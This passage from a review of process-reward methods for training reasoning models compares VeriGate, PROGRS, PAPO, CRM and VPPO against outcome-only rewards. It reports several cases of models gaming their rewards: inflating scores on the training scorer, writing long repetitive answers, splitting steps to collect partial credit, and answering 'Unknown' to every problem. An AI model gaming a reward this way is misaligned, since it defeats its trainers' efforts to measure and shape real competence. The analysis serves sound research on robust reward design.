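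VeriGate's step reward also has an old weakness, because it can favour some steps over others even when the scorer rates them all the same. It adds up the scores from each step to the end of the solution, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has two wrong solutions, one with five steps and one with ten, and every step scores 0.8. The first step of the longer solution gets a weight of +1.94, the first step of the shorter one gets +0.12, and the last step of each gets −1.33. Training therefore favours the start of the longer solution and discourages both final answers.

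Agrawal and colleagues prove that their weights don't change if the summed scores of a whole group are shifted or rescaled together. That removes one way of gaming the scorer, but the proof doesn't cover padding, which lengthens one solution relative to another. The scorer has no influence once any attempt succeeds, which limits the damage.

They also trained on problems where GRPO had found no correct answer. After training on the product of scores, solutions averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but only 0.03 on a different one, a clear sign of gaming. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14 on the same two scorers. They may have improved in ways the second scorer detects, but the share of correct answers was almost the same, at 1.6% for VeriGate and 1.7% for the product.

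### Comparing solutions with the same outcome

Another way to keep the scorer from outweighing the checked answer is to use it only to compare solutions that had the same outcome. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) does this for wrong answers. Its method, PROGRS, scores each solution by averaging its step scores, with a reduction where neighbouring scores fluctuate. It then subtracts the average score of the group's wrong solutions from the score of each wrong solution. Correct solutions keep their full scores.

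In one example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736, while the wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643. Subtracting that average left it with a bonus of only 0.093. Wrong solutions therefore get no bonus on average, though the most convincing ones still get a larger bonus than the others.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues apply this subtraction only to wrong solutions, which widens the gap in reward between right and wrong answers. They argue that it reduces noise without changing the average update, but that would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution. The average score of a wrong solution was about 0.56, so the subtraction is like adding 0.56 times the scorer's weight to the reward for a correct answer. Some of the benefit may come from this stronger outcome reward.

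A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PROGRS, using eight attempts per problem, reached 74.9% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards alone and 67.8% for PROGRS without the subtraction. Averaged over six benchmarks, the figures were 35.6%, 30.7% and 32.2%, in the same order. With a 7B model, PROGRS did best on three of the six. The efficiency comparison counts attempts and tokens but not the compute needed to run the scorer, a 7B model that reads every solution.

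*PAPO* uses the opposite half of the group, comparing the quality of *correct* solutions and giving wrong ones no credit for process. A general language model rates each solution as a whole, rather than step by step, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The trainer rescales the ratings among the correct solutions and the outcome rewards across the whole group, then adds the two.

Keeping the outcome reward and the rating separate was important. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 7B Qwen model reached 46.3% accuracy with the outcome reward alone and 46.7% when the trainer multiplied the outcome by the rating. Rescaling the ratings over all solutions raised accuracy to 49.6%, and rescaling them only among correct solutions raised it to 51.3%.

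*PAPO* also shows that comparing only correct solutions limits the damage from a bad signal. In one test, the researchers replaced the quality rating with a reward for length. When length was compared only among correct solutions, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and later fell to 40.5%. When it was compared among all solutions, accuracy fell to 1.7%. The model could earn more reward by writing more in both cases, but only in the second could it do so without solving the problem.

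With this safeguard, training can discourage correct answers that the judge marks down. Suppose seven of eight attempts are correct, and the judge gives six of them 1 and the other 0.5. That last solution gets +0.38 for its outcome and −2.45 for its quality, a total of −2.07, while the wrong answer gets −2.65. A correct solution always scores above a wrong one with eight attempts, but it can score below one with sixteen. If twelve of the sixteen are correct and the judge marks down just one of them, that solution gets −2.74 and the wrong answers get −1.73.

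### Building the outcome into the scorer

These methods check answers throughout training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, instead use known outcomes to train the scorer, then let it supply the rewards by itself. Their *Conditional Reward Model* (CRM) predicts h<sub>t</sub>, the probability that step t makes the solution unrecoverable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t is

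$$S_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k),$$

and the reward for a step is the change in its logarithm:

$$r_t=\log S_t-\log S_{t-1}=\log(1-h_t).$$

No step can earn more than zero, so repeating steps cannot raise the total. But this also means that repairing a mistake earns nothing. If the miscount in the counting problem is recoverable, an exact scorer gives zero to both the miscount and its correction.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify the reward with the theorem on potential-based shaping, but the reward does not meet the theorem's conditions. The rewards add up to log S<sub>T</sub>, where S<sub>T</sub> is the scorer's rating of the finished solution, so the final potential varies between solutions. Without checked answers, there is also no separate outcome reward to preserve. A harmless greeting could receive almost the maximum reward if the scorer found no mistake in it.

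This problem did not appear in their experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. CRM averaged 48.5% without checking any answers during reinforcement learning. Checked answers alone averaged 43.7%, and CRM and checked answers together averaged 49.7%. PURE without checked answers averaged 42.2%, and an ordinary process reward model averaged 36.9%. With the ordinary model, responses became long and extremely repetitive while the reward rose.

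CRM's result is the strongest evidence here that a learned step reward can work by itself. It contrasts with Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run. That run also depended on the last learned score, but it used a much smaller model on problems the model could rarely solve. CRM's lead over checked answers is uncertain because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. On one, CRM scored 43.3% alone and 33.3% with checked answers added, a difference of three problems.

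### Using the scorer only to find the first mistake

Researchers often test process reward models on finding the first wrong step in a solution, because that task has a clear answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, restrict the reward model to this task during training as well. In their method, VPPO, every token in a correct solution receives a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first mistake receive 0.5 and later ones receive 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's average.

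Suppose one of five attempts is right, and each of the others makes its first mistake 40% of the way through. The group's average score is 0.36, so the correct solution gets a weight of +0.64, the sound openings of the wrong attempts get +0.14, and everything after the mistakes gets −0.36. If four of the five are right, the average rises to 0.84 and the sound opening of the wrong attempt gets −0.34. For models that already reason well, Liu, Yu and colleagues replace negative weights on sound openings with zero.

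They found that 88% of wrong solutions contained at least one correct step before the first mistake, and that these openings made up 34% of the steps on average. They also tested whether such openings were useful on 30 contest problems. On eight of them, the model had failed all 32 attempts but found a correct answer when it continued from one of its own correct openings. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model sampled 32 continuations from each opening and so had up to 1,024 more attempts at each problem.

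The table shows average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics benchmarks. "Average score" adds the mean step score to the outcome reward. "Share correct" gives wrong solutions partial credit based on the proportion of steps before the first mistake.

| Model | GRPO, outcome only | Average score | Share correct | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
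| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO, and each update took about 10% longer. With 128 attempts at each problem in two contests, VPPO solved 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points more of the problems than GRPO did. This fits VPPO's aim of preserving good openings that have not yet led to a correct answer.

In an early version of VPPO, the model gamed the reward by splitting its steps. If a long step contains a mistake near its end, the scorer rejects the whole step. Splitting that step into many short ones moves most of its text into the sound opening, the part before the first mistake, which receives a reward of 0.5. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the end of each sound opening, for a length equal to that of the problem statement. The number of steps fell substantially and accuracy improved. But they chose that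 length because it worked best in their tests, and the method still depends on the model labelling its own steps.

VPPO also doesn't preserve the best policy. A strategy that always begins well but never succeeds earns 0.5 for its opening, while one that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise goes wrong at the first step averages 0.40. A lower reward for good openings would reduce this conflict but also weaken the signal on problems where every attempt fails.

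### What stricter guarantees leave to learn

If a solution's total reward depends only on its final answer, all wrong solutions earn the same reward, and so do all correct ones. Ai and colleagues wanted step scores to make the model prefer a promising wrong solution to a hopeless one, and a short correct solution to a long one, but step scores cannot do this under such a reward. To favour promising wrong solutions, a trainer has to reward some wrong solutions more than others, and the model can then learn to produce wrong solutions that score highly.

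The table shows which preferences each reward allows the scorer to create. The column for GRM assumes that the trainer compares whole-solution totals.

| Preference the scorer can create | GRM | ADOPS | VeriGate | PROGRS | PAPO | VPPO | PURE or CRM without checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong solution over another | No | Yes, up to a limit | Only if all attempts fail | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
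| One correct solution over another | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A wrong solution over a correct one | No | No | No | Only if the scorer's weight is above 2 | Not with eight attempts | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for safety within a group, but its safeguard offers no protection when no answer in the group is correct. VeriGate, PROGRS and VPPO train on such groups, so a model that keeps failing a problem could learn to get higher scores without solving it. ADOPS allows this too. PAPO avoids it by learning nothing about process from failures, so it cannot help with problems the model never solves.

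### The case for rewarding only the answer

The simplest safeguard is to drop the step reward. DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1 in 2025 and, as Cheng and colleagues note, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. R1's success showed that a model can learn long reasoning without a process reward model. But DeepSeek still worked on grading reasoning in its later DeepSeekMath-V2 project, which concerns mathematical reasoning that models can verify themselves. The rating instructions in *PAPO* come from that project.

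Later comparisons support part of DeepSeek's judgment, since they show that a badly designed step reward can easily be worse than none. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' tests, the two older ways of adding step scores did worse than outcome rewards in five of six comparisons. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried four alternatives to PROGRS, including rewarding individual steps and discarding solutions with unstable scores. With four attempts per problem, these alternatives reached 60.9% to 65.7% on the 500 MATH problems, below the 68.4% from outcome rewards with eight attempts.

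Even a well-designed method has to improve results enough to justify its extra computation. VeriGate and VPPO gained between one and three points over GRPO. VPPO's 10% longer running time seems reasonable for that gain, but many studies compare methods after equal numbers of updates or attempts rather than equal computation. The difference can matter a lot. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, outcome training won easily once both methods had the same number of tokens.

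Outcome rewards also have failures. In *PAPO*'s main experiment, outcome training peaked at 46.3% after 750 updates and fell to 43.0% by update 1,090. Over the whole run, the share of attempts that provided no training signal, because the answers in their group were all right or all wrong, rose from about 40% to 69%.

A model can game an outcome reward too. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on chains of equations about restaurant dish prices. Half of the problems lacked an equation needed for the answer, and the correct response to these was "Unknown". With outcome-only GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, so they got only the unanswerable half right.

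Liu, Dhole and colleagues tested two alternatives to step rewards. In one experiment, they added a correct worked solution to each group of attempts, so that GRPO always had a success to learn from. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60.6%, 65.7% and 99.3% for the three models. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on easier problems before the hard ones. Two models then reached 94.1% and 97.1%, but the smallest stayed at 50%. Neither approach needs a scorer that the model could learn to game, but the first requires worked solutions and the second requires easy problems that the model can already sometimes solve.
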